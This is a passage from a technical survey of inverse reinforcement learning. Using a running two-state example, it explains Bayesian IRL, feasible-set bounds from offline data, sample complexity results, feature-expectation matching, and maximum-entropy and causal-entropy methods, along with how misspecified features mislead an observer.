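Ramachandran and Amir combine these factors with a prior. Their observer sees state-action pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ and computes

$$P(R\mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_a e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a)}},$$

where $Q^*$ is the value under strictly optimal play for $R$. The number $\alpha$ is the inverse of the temperature and expresses how confident the observer is that the agent picks good actions. The agent may make mistakes, but it must be pursuing its reward rather than exploring, and its policy must stay the same over time.

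The prior encodes what the observer knows about the environment. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if the observer knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends if a few states are goals. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, since a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure.

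The choice of prior has a large effect when there is little data. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable $\Delta$ after sixteen steps is about 1.37, well below the 2.20 that maximizes the likelihood. After 1,600 steps it is 2.18. The prior also keeps the most probable $\Delta$ finite when every step ends at B.

However, the prior always matters for the part of the reward that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. The paths carry no information about $R(A) + R(B)$, so its posterior is the same as its prior. The observer's standard deviation for $R(B)$ alone starts at 1 and falls towards 0.71, but never below it, however long he watches.

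The main reason to report a posterior is that different rewards can explain the same behavior. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which the agent keeps returning to a state $s_1$. From there, its preferred action keeps it at $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and takes it to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. The agent may value $s_1$ itself, or it may go there because it values $s_2$ or $s_3$. A single best estimate would include only one of these explanations. The posterior includes all three, although how it divides probability among rewards that fit equally well depends on the observer's prior.

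Nobody can write this posterior down for a realistic problem, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward on a grid and finds the optimal policy. It then proposes a neighbouring reward and accepts it with probability $\min(1, \text{posterior ratio})$. For a fixed policy, $Q$ is a linear function of the reward, so checking whether the old policy is still optimal takes little computation. If it isn't, a few steps of policy iteration usually find the new optimal policy. The average of the samples estimates the mean reward. An observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf can plan with that mean, because Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for it minimizes the expected loss over the posterior.

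They also prove that the sampler converges quickly under a uniform prior, but the proof only covers posteriors that are fairly flat. It requires rewards no larger than about $1/N$ for $N$ states. Shrinking the rewards to meet this limit while keeping $\alpha$ fixed makes the agent look more random, which changes the posterior. Raising $\alpha$ to compensate brings back a factor in the bound that is exponential in $\alpha N R_{\max}$. The limit is therefore a real restriction, although they dismiss it on the grounds that one can rescale the rewards afterwards. The proof also treats the denominators in the formula above as constant, although they depend on $R$. Without the denominators, adding the same amount to every reward would raise the apparent likelihood. The sampler may still work well in practice.

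Ramachandran and Amir tested their method in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of agent. One had learned its policy by trial and error and stopped a little short of the optimum, while the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both kinds, their method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior.

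Other methods for this setting are designed to return a single reward estimate. Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour scores higher than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs from it. Klein and colleagues (2012) treat the problem as classification. The state is the input, the agent's action is the correct label, and the weights that the classifier learns for scoring actions also serve as the weights of the reward. These methods can take much less computation than sampling, but a single estimate doesn't show whether it is based on 16 steps or 1,600, so the observer has to estimate its uncertainty in some other way.

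### Places the agent never visits

Suppose the example also has a third place, C. No road leads to C from A or B, but an agent at C could stay there or go to A. If every recorded path starts at A or B, $R(C)$ does not appear in the likelihood, so the observer learns nothing about it, however many paths are recorded.

An observer with the whole policy could look up what the agent would do at C. If the agent would stay half the time, then $V(C) = V(A)$, and with $R(A) = 0$ the value formula gives $R(C) = \ln 16 - \ln 8 \approx 0.69$. If it would stay three quarters of the time, $R(C)$ would be 2.197, the same as $R(B)$.

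Suppose instead that roads connect all three places, so the agent could have gone to C at any step. It ended 12 steps at B, 4 at A and none at C, and its absence from C is now evidence about $R(C)$. If C were as good as A, the agent would end a fifth of its steps there, and the chance of avoiding C sixteen times in a row would be $(4/5)^{16}$, or about 3%. After 1,600 steps without a visit, the observer could put $R(C)$ at least 9.8 below $R(A)$ with 95% confidence. But he could set no lower limit, since the agent would be expected to stay away whether $R(C)$ were −20 or −1,000. If he saw the policy itself, he would know the exact probability of going to C. If that were one in a million, $R(C)$ would be about 24.9 below $R(A)$.

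One way to fill such gaps is to assume that the rewards of different states depend on the same parameters. If the reward is modeled as a weighted sum of woods and water, the weights learned at A and B also apply at C, which has both. This extrapolation can be wrong if the reward depends on features the model omits.

The gaps are wider if the observer has to learn the environment from the same records. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study an observer who has a fixed dataset and cannot experiment. They assume the agent is strictly optimal and look for its feasible set, which is all the rewards that would make its policy optimal. Earlier definitions required the policy to be optimal in every state, but theirs requires only that it earn the most from the agent's actual starting point, so it need not be optimal in states the agent never reaches.

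A dataset with gaps isn't enough to identify even the set of rewards that fit the agent's behaviour. Whether an action was worth avoiding depends on where it leads, and no amount of data shows this if nobody in the dataset took that action. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets that bound the true one. The inner set contains the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour wherever the unseen actions might lead, and the outer set contains the rewards that fit for at least one possibility. They prove that these are the tightest bounds anyone can learn from such data.

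In the two-place world, suppose a strictly optimal agent goes from A to B and stays, and the observer has never seen the other actions. The inner set consists of all rewards with $R(B) \ge R(A)$, because going to B and staying is then optimal wherever the unseen actions lead. But if the unseen actions also lead to B, the agent had no real choice and any reward would fit, so the outer set excludes nothing. A second dataset from someone who tried the other actions would close the gap between the two sets. Lazzati and colleagues include such a dataset in their setup and report a negative result for observers who have only a deterministic agent's own paths.

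### How much data is enough

The error of ±1.15 in the example shrinks with the square root of the number of steps because the observer knows everything except one number. Theorists have worked out the rates under weaker assumptions, and these depend on what the observer has to learn.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for the entire feasible set. Their observer can pick any state, action and time step and see where the action leads and what the agent does there, which is far more than watching paths. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward in the true set must lie within $\varepsilon$ of some reward in the estimated set, and the reverse. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the number of samples in the hardest cases is at least of order

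$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right).$$

The factor $H^3$ becomes $H^2$ if the transition probabilities are the same at every time step. Sampling everything equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so cleverer sampling can't do much better in the worst case. With the constants from the theorem, a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps requires about 6.8 million samples when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1/32$.

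Almost all of these samples go into learning the environment. The main theorem assumes that the observer already knows the agent's policy, so he could calculate the feasible set without data if he also knew the transition probabilities. We therefore can't use the worst case to estimate how many trips Alice must make when the observer has a map of the city.

Metelli and co-authors showed in 2021 that uniform sampling needs fewer samples for an easier target, on the order of $\gamma^2 SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ up to logarithmic factors. They compared the two sets through one reference pair of rewards and measured the error in $Q$. The 2023 guarantee covers every reward in both sets, which adds the extra factor of $S$.

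Metelli and colleagues also found that assuming the reward depends only on the state, though otherwise a good way to reduce ambiguity, can turn a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities into a large error in the set of inferred rewards. Suppose a strictly optimal agent chooses between two actions. One leads to place A or place B with equal probability, and the other leads to A with probability slightly above one half and to B otherwise. If the agent picks the second action, it must like A at least as much as B. But an observer who estimates that action's probability of reaching A as slightly below one half will infer the opposite preference. A tiny error cannot have this effect if the reward may also depend on the action and the time step, because a small bonus for the action can offset the error.

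For Lazzati and colleagues' fixed dataset, the number of paths needed from the agent itself does not depend on $\varepsilon$. Their agent is deterministic, so seeing it once in a state shows what it does there. The observer only needs enough paths to see every state the agent ever reaches. If a state occurs on one path in a hundred, the observer needs 299 paths for a 95% chance of seeing it. The number of paths needed to learn the environment still grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Gaps in coverage limit how close either dataset can bring the inner and outer sets.

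A soft-optimal agent requires more observation, because the observer has to estimate probabilities. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, consider a single long path of $N$ steps in a continuous environment. They first estimate the policy by maximum likelihood and then compute a reward from it. If a state is a point in a $d$-dimensional cube and $Q$ has roughly $\beta$ derivatives, the mean squared error falls like

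$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better by more than such factors. With $\beta = 2$, halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 128 times as much in ten. If the policy belongs to a family with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error falls like $1/N$, up to logarithms, as in the two-place world.

The result assumes that the observer knows $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, that the agent takes every action with at least some minimum probability, and that the influence of the starting state on the path fades quickly. If it fades slowly, the path counts as a shorter one. The error is an average over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them, so a large mistake about a rarely visited state adds little to it.

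Belomestny and colleagues state that their estimate converges to a canonical reward, which need not be the true one. Among all the rewards that explain the policy, the canonical reward has the smallest mean square along the agent's path. In the two-place world, it gives the agent 0.44 more for being at B than at A, and another 0.88 for choosing to go to B. The true reward gives 2.197 for being at B and nothing for the choice. Both rewards produce $p = 3/4$. More data brings the estimate closer to 0.44 and 0.88 but does not reduce the gap between those values and the true reward.

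This ambiguity does not affect the answers to some questions. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that an observer can use $\ln \pi$ in place of the true reward to compare two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. For example, an agent starting at A could always go to B or toss a coin at every step. Under the true reward, leaving out the entropy bonus, these policies are worth 2.197 and 1.099. Under $\ln \pi$ they are worth −0.575 and −1.674. The difference is 1.099 in both cases.

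The observer can also predict what the agent would do if it lost an action. If the agent could no longer go from A to B, it would choose to remain at B about 91% of the time under both rewards. The two rewards agree because removing an action leaves the transition probabilities of the remaining actions unchanged. In the earlier case, where both actions at A left the agent at A, $\ln\pi$ gave the wrong prediction because an action still existed but led somewhere new.

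Van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals for quantities like these that remain valid when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the policy and the environment. Such methods often converge slowly, and putting their output directly into a formula gives a biased answer. A correction term removes the leading part of the bias, so the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent paths. This requires the estimated log-policy to converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and certain products of errors to vanish faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The observer must also fit the models and compute the estimate on separate data, and the paths must cover every state and action with positive probability, which rules out a place like C.

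In simulations with 2,500 to 10,000 paths, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 90% to 97% of runs. With 10,000 paths, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy.

Van der Laan and colleagues used 731 episodes of illness among employed people, taken from a 1987 US survey, to estimate what would happen if patients couldn't see a doctor during the first three days. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted number of visits fell by 0.225, with an interval from 0.197 to 0.253. The estimated value rose by 0.379, but this value leaves out the entropy bonus. An agent that maximizes the sum of the two can't increase that sum by losing an option, so the rise doesn't mean that patients would be better off.

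These intervals account only for sampling error. If the reward for working without seeing a doctor is set to zero by convention, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing one is 0.18 at $\gamma = 0.90$ and 0.86 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The data don't determine which discount factor is right, so each interval is conditional on the analyst's choice.

To predict behaviour in a changed environment, the observer may need to see the agent in more than one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer choose which ones. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then picks those that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The number of paths it needs for a transferable reward grows at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available.

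### When the agent sees only part of its world

Perfect records can mislead an observer who overestimates what the agent knew, as with Alice and the traffic jam. Suppose the agent in the two-place world completely trusts a sensor that reports the wrong place one time in four. With probability 3/4 it picks the action it thinks leads to B, but it ends the step at B with probability $\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{4} = \frac{5}{8}$. An observer who assumes the agent sees perfectly will settle on $\Delta = 2\ln\frac{5}{3} \approx 1.02$, less than half the true value, and more data will make him more confident in this estimate.

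Choi and Kim avoid this error by assuming that the observer knows the agent's belief $b$ at every step. After taking action $a$ and receiving a signal $o$, the agent updates its belief to

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o|s',a)\sum_s P(s'|s,a)\,b(s).$$

The belief contains everything the agent knows about its situation, so the agent's choice depends only on the belief. The likelihood of a path is again a product with one factor per step, with $\pi_R(a_t|b_t)$ in place of $\pi_R(a_t|s_t)$. In the example, the observer would compare each choice with where the agent thought it was and recover $\Delta = 2\ln 3$.

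An observer can't record an agent's beliefs from outside, so unless the agent is a robot that logs them, he has to reconstruct them from its initial belief, every signal it received and the model it uses to interpret those signals. He also has to assume that it applies Bayes' rule correctly. He needs the agent's own model because it may differ from how the sensor really behaves. If he reconstructed the beliefs above using the sensor's real error rate of one in four, he would give the agent doubts that it doesn't have. For Alice, he would need to know what she could see through the windscreen, what she had heard on the radio and how much she trusted it.

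Unvisited states also become a bigger problem. With two places, a belief is a number between 0 and 1. With a hundred places, a belief is 99 such numbers, and the agent may never hold exactly the same one twice. Any finite set of paths then misses almost every belief the agent could have. The observer can generalize to the missed beliefs only because the reward still belongs to the places, so the expected reward under any belief is a weighted average of the same hundred rewards.

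## When only the average features of the paths are known

An observer who knows the policy or has recorded paths can look up what the agent does in a particular state. An observer who has only feature expectations can't. He has a short list of numbers, and each number averages over every state and every trip. For an agent with policy $\pi$, these numbers estimate

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\phi(s_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2) + \dots\right],$$

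where the average covers the starting state, the agent's choices and any randomness in the environment.

To relate these numbers to the reward, we also assume that the reward is linear in the features: $R(s) = \theta\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\theta$ contains one fixed weight per feature. Because the weights are the same at every step, they factor out of the sum, and the policy's expected discounted reward is $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same $\mu$ therefore have the same expected discounted reward, whatever the weights are.

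How strong this assumption is depends on the list of features. If every state has its own feature, any reward on states is linear in the features, and $\mu$ is the list of discounted state visitation frequencies. If the list contains only woods and water, we assume that a lakeside wood is worth exactly as much to Alice as a wood and a lake separately, and that nothing else about a road matters to her.

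The two-place world needs only one feature, "is at B", with weight $\theta = \Delta$. The agent starts at A and ends every step at B with probability 3/4. The discounts $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots$ add up to 1, so $\mu = 0.75$. Multiplying $\mu$ by the weight, $2\ln 3$, gives back the agent's expected reward of 1.648.

### Matching the averages

If the agent is strictly optimal, no policy can earn more than it does, so the weights must satisfy $\theta\cdot\mu_i \le \theta\cdot\mu_E$ for every policy $i$, where $\mu_E$ is the agent's feature expectations. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, calls checking all these inequalities "the hard way", because their number grows exponentially. In the two-place world they are easy to check. Policies that start at A can reach any $\mu$ from 0 to 1. When $\mu_E = 0.75$, for every nonzero $\theta$ some policy earns more than the agent, so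 only $\theta = 0$ satisfies the inequalities. An observer who assumes strict optimality must therefore conclude that the agent does not care about B, even though it ends three quarters of its steps there.

Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by changing the aim. They wanted a program that performs a task as well as the agent does, and for that purpose nobody needs to know $\theta$. Suppose a policy $\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the agent's. Then for all weights of length at most 1,

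$$|\theta\cdot\mu(\pi) - \theta\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|\theta\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because the bound holds for all such weights, it holds for the true ones. (If the true weights have length 5, the bound is $5\varepsilon$.)

Their algorithm finds such a policy by trying out weights $w$:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
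2. Find the $w$ of length at most 1 under which the agent beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for $w$, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

A simpler version replaces the optimization in step 2 with the subtraction $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, where $\bar\mu$ is a running mixture of the feature expectations found so far and moves closer to $\mu_E$ with each iteration. At the end, a person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each path and following it throughout.

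In the two-place world, the algorithm needs only two trial weights. Let the first policy be "always go to A", with $\mu = 0$. The best trial weight is $w = 1$, with a margin of 0.75, and the optimal policy for it is "always go to B", with $\mu = 1$. Now no nonzero $w$ gives the agent a higher return than both policies, so the best margin is 0, at $w = 0$, and the algorithm stops. The mixture that matches $\mu_E$ goes to B and stays there on three paths out of four, and never leaves A on the fourth. Under the true weight of 2.197, it earns 1.648, the same as the agent, although the agent goes back and forth and the mixture never does. Neither of the trial weights, 1 and 0, equals the true weight.

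Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers only performance and that the algorithm need not recover the reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents feature matching as the answer to the ambiguity of rewards. Matching is enough for someone who wants the task done, but it reveals little about what the agent values.

Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many paths the observer needs. With $k$ features between 0 and 1, a policy will come within $\varepsilon$ of the agent's value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of paths is at least

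$$m = \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For the two-place world with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives about 2,950 paths, a very conservative number. The agent's discounted time at B has a standard deviation of only 0.25 from path to path, so about 24 paths would bring the average within 0.1 of its true value 95% of the time.

Their first experiment showed a similar gap between theory and practice. The world was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, and each region had a one in ten chance of carrying a reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula requires about ten million paths to come within 1% of the largest possible value, but in the experiment a few paths were enough to approach the agent's performance. A program that copied the agent's action wherever one had been observed, and otherwise acted at random, needed far more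 paths.

The second experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and could take any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, they picked a policy for each style by inspection, and all five resembled the demonstrations. In the nice style, the driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the policy 60.4%. In the nasty style, the difference was larger, with the driver there 47.0% of the time and the policy 57.6%.

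Abbeel and Ng point out that this experiment had no true reward, so they could not measure performance. They note that the weights mostly make intuitive sense. For the nice style, collisions had the most negative weight of those they list. But a close match in the averages isn't always close enough. The nice driver had no collisions in two minutes, while the program registered a collision in about 0.01% of its readings. At ten readings a second, that is roughly one every 17 minutes.

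### The least committed distribution over paths

The mixture above and the soft-optimal agent share the same $\mu$, and so do infinitely many other policies. If an agent in the two-place world leaves A with probability $x$ and stays at B with probability $y$, then

$$\mu = \frac{2x}{2 + x - y},$$

and every pair with $5x + 3y = 6$ gives 0.75. One such agent leaves A with probability 0.6 and never leaves B again. Another always leaves A and stays at B one time in three.

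Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those that match the observed averages. Any other choice would favour some paths over others in ways that the averages do not justify.

To find that distribution, maximize $-\sum P\ln P$ over all paths, with a Lagrange multiplier for each average that has to match. At the maximum, $\ln P$ equals a constant plus the multipliers times the features of the path. In an environment without randomness this means

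$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\text{path})}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f$ is the sum of the features along the path and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers play the role of reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a path $e$ times as likely.

The observer still has to find $\theta$. With $\bar f$ for the observed average, the average log-likelihood per path is $\theta\cdot\bar f - \ln Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

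$$\bar f - E_\theta[f],$$

the observed features minus the expected ones. If the agent saw more woods than the current weights predict, the weight on woods goes up. The log-likelihood has no false peaks in a deterministic environment, so small steps in this direction lead to the best weights. There are far too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features in two sweeps. A backward sweep from the end of the path gives the probability of each action in each state, and a forward sweep from the start gives the state visitation frequencies.

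This model can assign different probabilities to paths from the one Ramachandran and Amir use. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one town to another. At the first junction, one road is route 3, and the other later forks into routes 1 and 2. Ramachandran and Amir's agent compares the best outcome along each road, finds them equal and takes either road with probability 1/2. It chooses the same way at the later fork, so route 3 gets probability 1/2 and routes 1 and 2 get 1/4 each. Under maximum entropy, each route gets 1/3.

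Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on position data they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles, which they divided into about 13,000 trips. They modeled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections). They described each route with 22 features, which measured the miles on each type of road and counted the turns of each kind. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest, and predicted the other 7,403 routes from their origins and destinations.

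| Method | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model's advantage over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but small. The comparison with the fastest route, which requires no learning, is more informative, because it shows that learning the drivers' preferences for roads and turns added about six percentage points to the share of distance predicted correctly. The maximum-entropy model also gave the drivers' actual routes an average log-probability of −6.85, compared with −7.91 for the action-by-action model. If the logarithms are natural, that is a factor of nearly three in probability.

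As far as Ziebart and colleagues knew in 2008, this was the largest data set anyone had used for IRL. They had every trip on record, but the fit used only each trip's origin and destination, along with the totals of 22 features.

### Random environments

The formula for $P(\text{path})$ assumes that the agent can choose its path, but in a random environment it chooses only its actions. Ziebart and colleagues suggested multiplying each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions, as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

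*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example of how this fails. An agent can take a safe path to a goal through a halfway point, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a bad state otherwise. The goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100. Without discounting, the approximation gives a weight of $e$ to the safe path, $e/2$ to the shortcut that reaches the goal, and $e^{-100}/2$ to the shortcut that reaches the bad state. The resulting probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and practically 0. No agent could behave this way, because an agent that tries the shortcut ends up in the bad state as often as at the goal. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, so a soft-optimal agent would almost never try it.

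The error carries over to the inferred reward. Suppose the observer sees that the agent never takes the shortcut. Lowering the reward of the bad state can't explain this, because the approximation gives the unlucky path almost no weight. The fit will instead raise the reward of the halfway point, and the observer will conclude that the agent enjoys being there.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the approach to random environments, and Ziebart later introduced the version that is now standard. It changes which entropy the observer maximizes. The entropy of a whole path has two parts, the randomness of the agent's choices and the randomness of the environment's responses. Maximizing the sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The causal entropy keeps only the first part:

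$$H_c = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right].$$

Gleave and Toyer show that the policy that maximizes $H_c$ while matching the averages is the soft-optimal policy for the reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s)$, with $\lambda = 1$. Until now, the entropy bonus was an assumption about what the agent receives. Here the same policy follows from the observer's decision to assume nothing beyond the averages. That decision is a good reason to predict with this policy, but it isn't evidence that the agent gets a bonus for choosing at random.

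In the two-place world, the candidates with $\mu = 0.75$ spend a discounted time of 1.25 at A and 0.75 at B, so their causal entropy is $1.25\,h(x) + 0.75\,h(y)$, where $h$ is the entropy of a two-way choice. This entropy is 1.125 for the agent with $x = y = 3/4$, 0.926 for the one with $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.5$, and 0.841 for the one that never leaves B. The maximum is at $x = y$, as expected when the reward depends only on the place.

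To find the weight, the observer could start at $\theta = 0$, where the predicted $\mu$ is 0.5. The observed value is higher, so the observer raises $\theta$ until the prediction matches, at $\theta = 2\ln 3$. Since $\mu$ equals $p$ in this example, the earlier formula for $\hat\Delta$ gives the same answer directly.

If the model is right and the observer knows $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, he can learn as much about $\Delta$ from the single number 0.75 as from the complete policy.

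### When the averages lose nothing

A statistic is sufficient if someone who has it can learn nothing more about the unknown quantity from the full data. Under the maximum-entropy path model, the likelihood of $N$ paths with the same start and length is

$$L(\theta) = e^{N\left(\theta\cdot\bar f \,-\, \ln Z(\theta)\right)}.$$

The likelihood depends on the data only through $N$ and $\bar f$, so the average features are sufficient. An observer who has the averages reaches the same posterior as one who has every path. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski rely on this when they describe inference in this setting as a function of $\theta\cdot\hat\mu$.

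For example, if the agent in the two-place world makes ten choices without discounting and also collects the reward of the place where it ends up, it ends each step at B with probability 9/10. A path with $n$ visits to B has probability $0.9^n\, 0.1^{10-n}$ regardless of their order, so the observer needs only the number of visits.

The equivalence is no longer exact when the agent discounts the future. Its choice at step 50 reveals as much about $\Delta$ as its choice at step 1, but $\mu$ weights the later visit by $\gamma^{50}$. Gleave and Toyer preserve the link to maximum likelihood with a "discounted likelihood", which raises the probability of the action at step $t$ to the power $\gamma^t$. They note that the result is not a proper probability distribution.

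The loss can be large. In the example, matching $\mu$ over $N$ paths gives $\Delta$ a standard error of about $2.67/\sqrt N$, however long the paths are. An observer with full records achieves the same precision from just three steps per path. In general a path counts for $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ steps in this world, which is 199 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. (The exact sum for a single path would tell him more, because with $\gamma = 1/2$ its binary digits are the path itself. Averaging over many paths scrambles them.)

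The average also loses information when actions have random outcomes. Suppose each action in the two-place world leads to the wrong place one time in ten. The agent now chooses "go to B" with probability 0.71 and arrives there with probability 0.67. A full record shows the choices, but the average shows only the arrivals, which are a less reliable guide to the reward because some actions fail. Even without discounting, the observer needs about 1.7 times as many steps to reach the same precision as with a full record. Gleave and Toyer's proof that matching averages is the same as maximizing likelihood correspondingly requires each transition in the data to occur exactly as often as its probability implies, which is nearly true of a large sample but may not be of a small one.

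### A wrong model that goes unnoticed

More data repairs both of these losses, but it does not help when the assumed path model is wrong. The observer may never discover that error from the averages alone.

An agent that leaves A with probability 0.9 and stays at B with probability 0.5 has a $\mu$ of 0.75, so the observer infers $\Delta = 2\ln 3$, exactly as for the original agent. Yet no reward on places alone produces this behaviour, since any such reward would make the agent head for B with the same probability from both places. An observer who saw full paths would soon detect the mismatch. In a hundred steps, the agent makes about 36 choices at A and 64 at B, and the two frequencies of heading for B would typically differ by about four standard errors.

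One reward that does produce the policy is $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ for being at B, plus a bonus of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for every move. The observer underestimates the reward for being at B and misses the bonus for moving, so his predictions fail when the circumstances change. If the agent started at B instead of A, he would predict a discounted time at B of 1.75, but the true figure is 1.58.

Someone who only wants to copy the agent's performance also loses something. An imitator that follows the inferred policy spends just as much discounted time at B but makes 1.125 discounted moves where the agent makes 1.5. It earns 3.27, which is 11% less than the agent's 3.68. Abbeel and Ng prove that the shortfall is at most proportional to the largest amount of reward that the features leave out in any state. Many small omissions therefore reduce the imitator's reward only slightly, but the bound does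 not rule out a large shortfall when one omission is large.

A second feature that counts moves would solve the problem in this example. The observer would see an average of 1.5 for this feature where his model predicts 1.125, and refitting with both features would recover $\ln 15$ and $\ln 3$ exactly. With one feature for every combination of state and action, the observer could calculate the policy from the averages. For example, the agent spends a discounted time of 1.25 at A and chooses to move for 1.125 of it, so its probability of moving there is 1.125/1.25 = 0.9. Depending on which features are listed, the observer can therefore learn anything from almost nothing to the agent's complete behaviour in the states it visits.

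Omitted features are more misleading when they are correlated with included ones. Suppose Alice doesn't care about trees but hates traffic, and the wooded roads near her are quiet. An observer whose only features are woods and water will infer a positive weight on woods, and his model will match her average exposure to woods exactly. If the city then opens a busy road through the forest, he will predict that she takes it. The fitting procedure adjusts one weight per average until all the averages agree, so the exact match was no evidence for his model.

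### Learned features and whole distributions

Linear rewards and matched averages remain common in current theory. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies them to large populations in which each agent responds to the crowd's behaviour. The result is similar to Abbeel and Ng's: a policy that solves the matching problem is a best response to the observed crowd under the true reward, even though the true weights remain unknown.

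*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) aims to match the whole distribution of the total reward per path, not just its average, including in a variant where the reward is an unknown weighted sum of known features. In the two-place world, the soft-optimal agent and Abbeel and Ng's mixture have the same average discounted time at B, but their distributions differ. The standard deviation from path to path is 0.25 for the agent and 0.43 for the mixture, which gets either 1 or 0. A person who dislikes risk would not regard the mixture as a good copy of the agent.

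In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) remove the need for a hand-written list of features. Their program learns the features while it learns to imitate, for instance by training a network to predict the next state from the current features and the action. It also learns successor features, the feature expectations from each state and action onward. It then changes its policy directly to shrink the gap between its own feature expectations and the agent's.

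They tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, including some with walking and running bodies. The agent was a program trained on each task's known reward, so they could measure performance, which Abbeel and Ng could not do in their driving experiment. The imitator was given only the states from a single demonstration. Its average score was 16% higher than that of the competing methods, some of which also received the actions. Features learned by predicting the next state worked best overall, while random features did well on four-legged bodies and poorly on the others.

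The method still assumes that the features are rich enough to express the agent's reward. Jain and colleagues conjecture that learned features will satisfy this assumption, and the scores support this conjecture for these tasks. A good score is weaker evidence about the reward itself, because an imitator can score well with the wrong reward.

The method never settles on a reward. At each stage, the direction of improvement is $w = \mu_E - \mu(\pi)$, which closely resembles the subtraction in Abbeel and Ng's simpler algorithm. This difference shrinks as the imitator improves and is zero at a perfect match, just as the last trial weight was in the two-place world. An observer who wanted the agent's reward could fit maximum-entropy weights to the learned features afterwards. But each weight would belong to an output of a neural network, and the observer would still have to work out whether that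 output was related to woods or water.

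## When each state is seen only as a probability distribution

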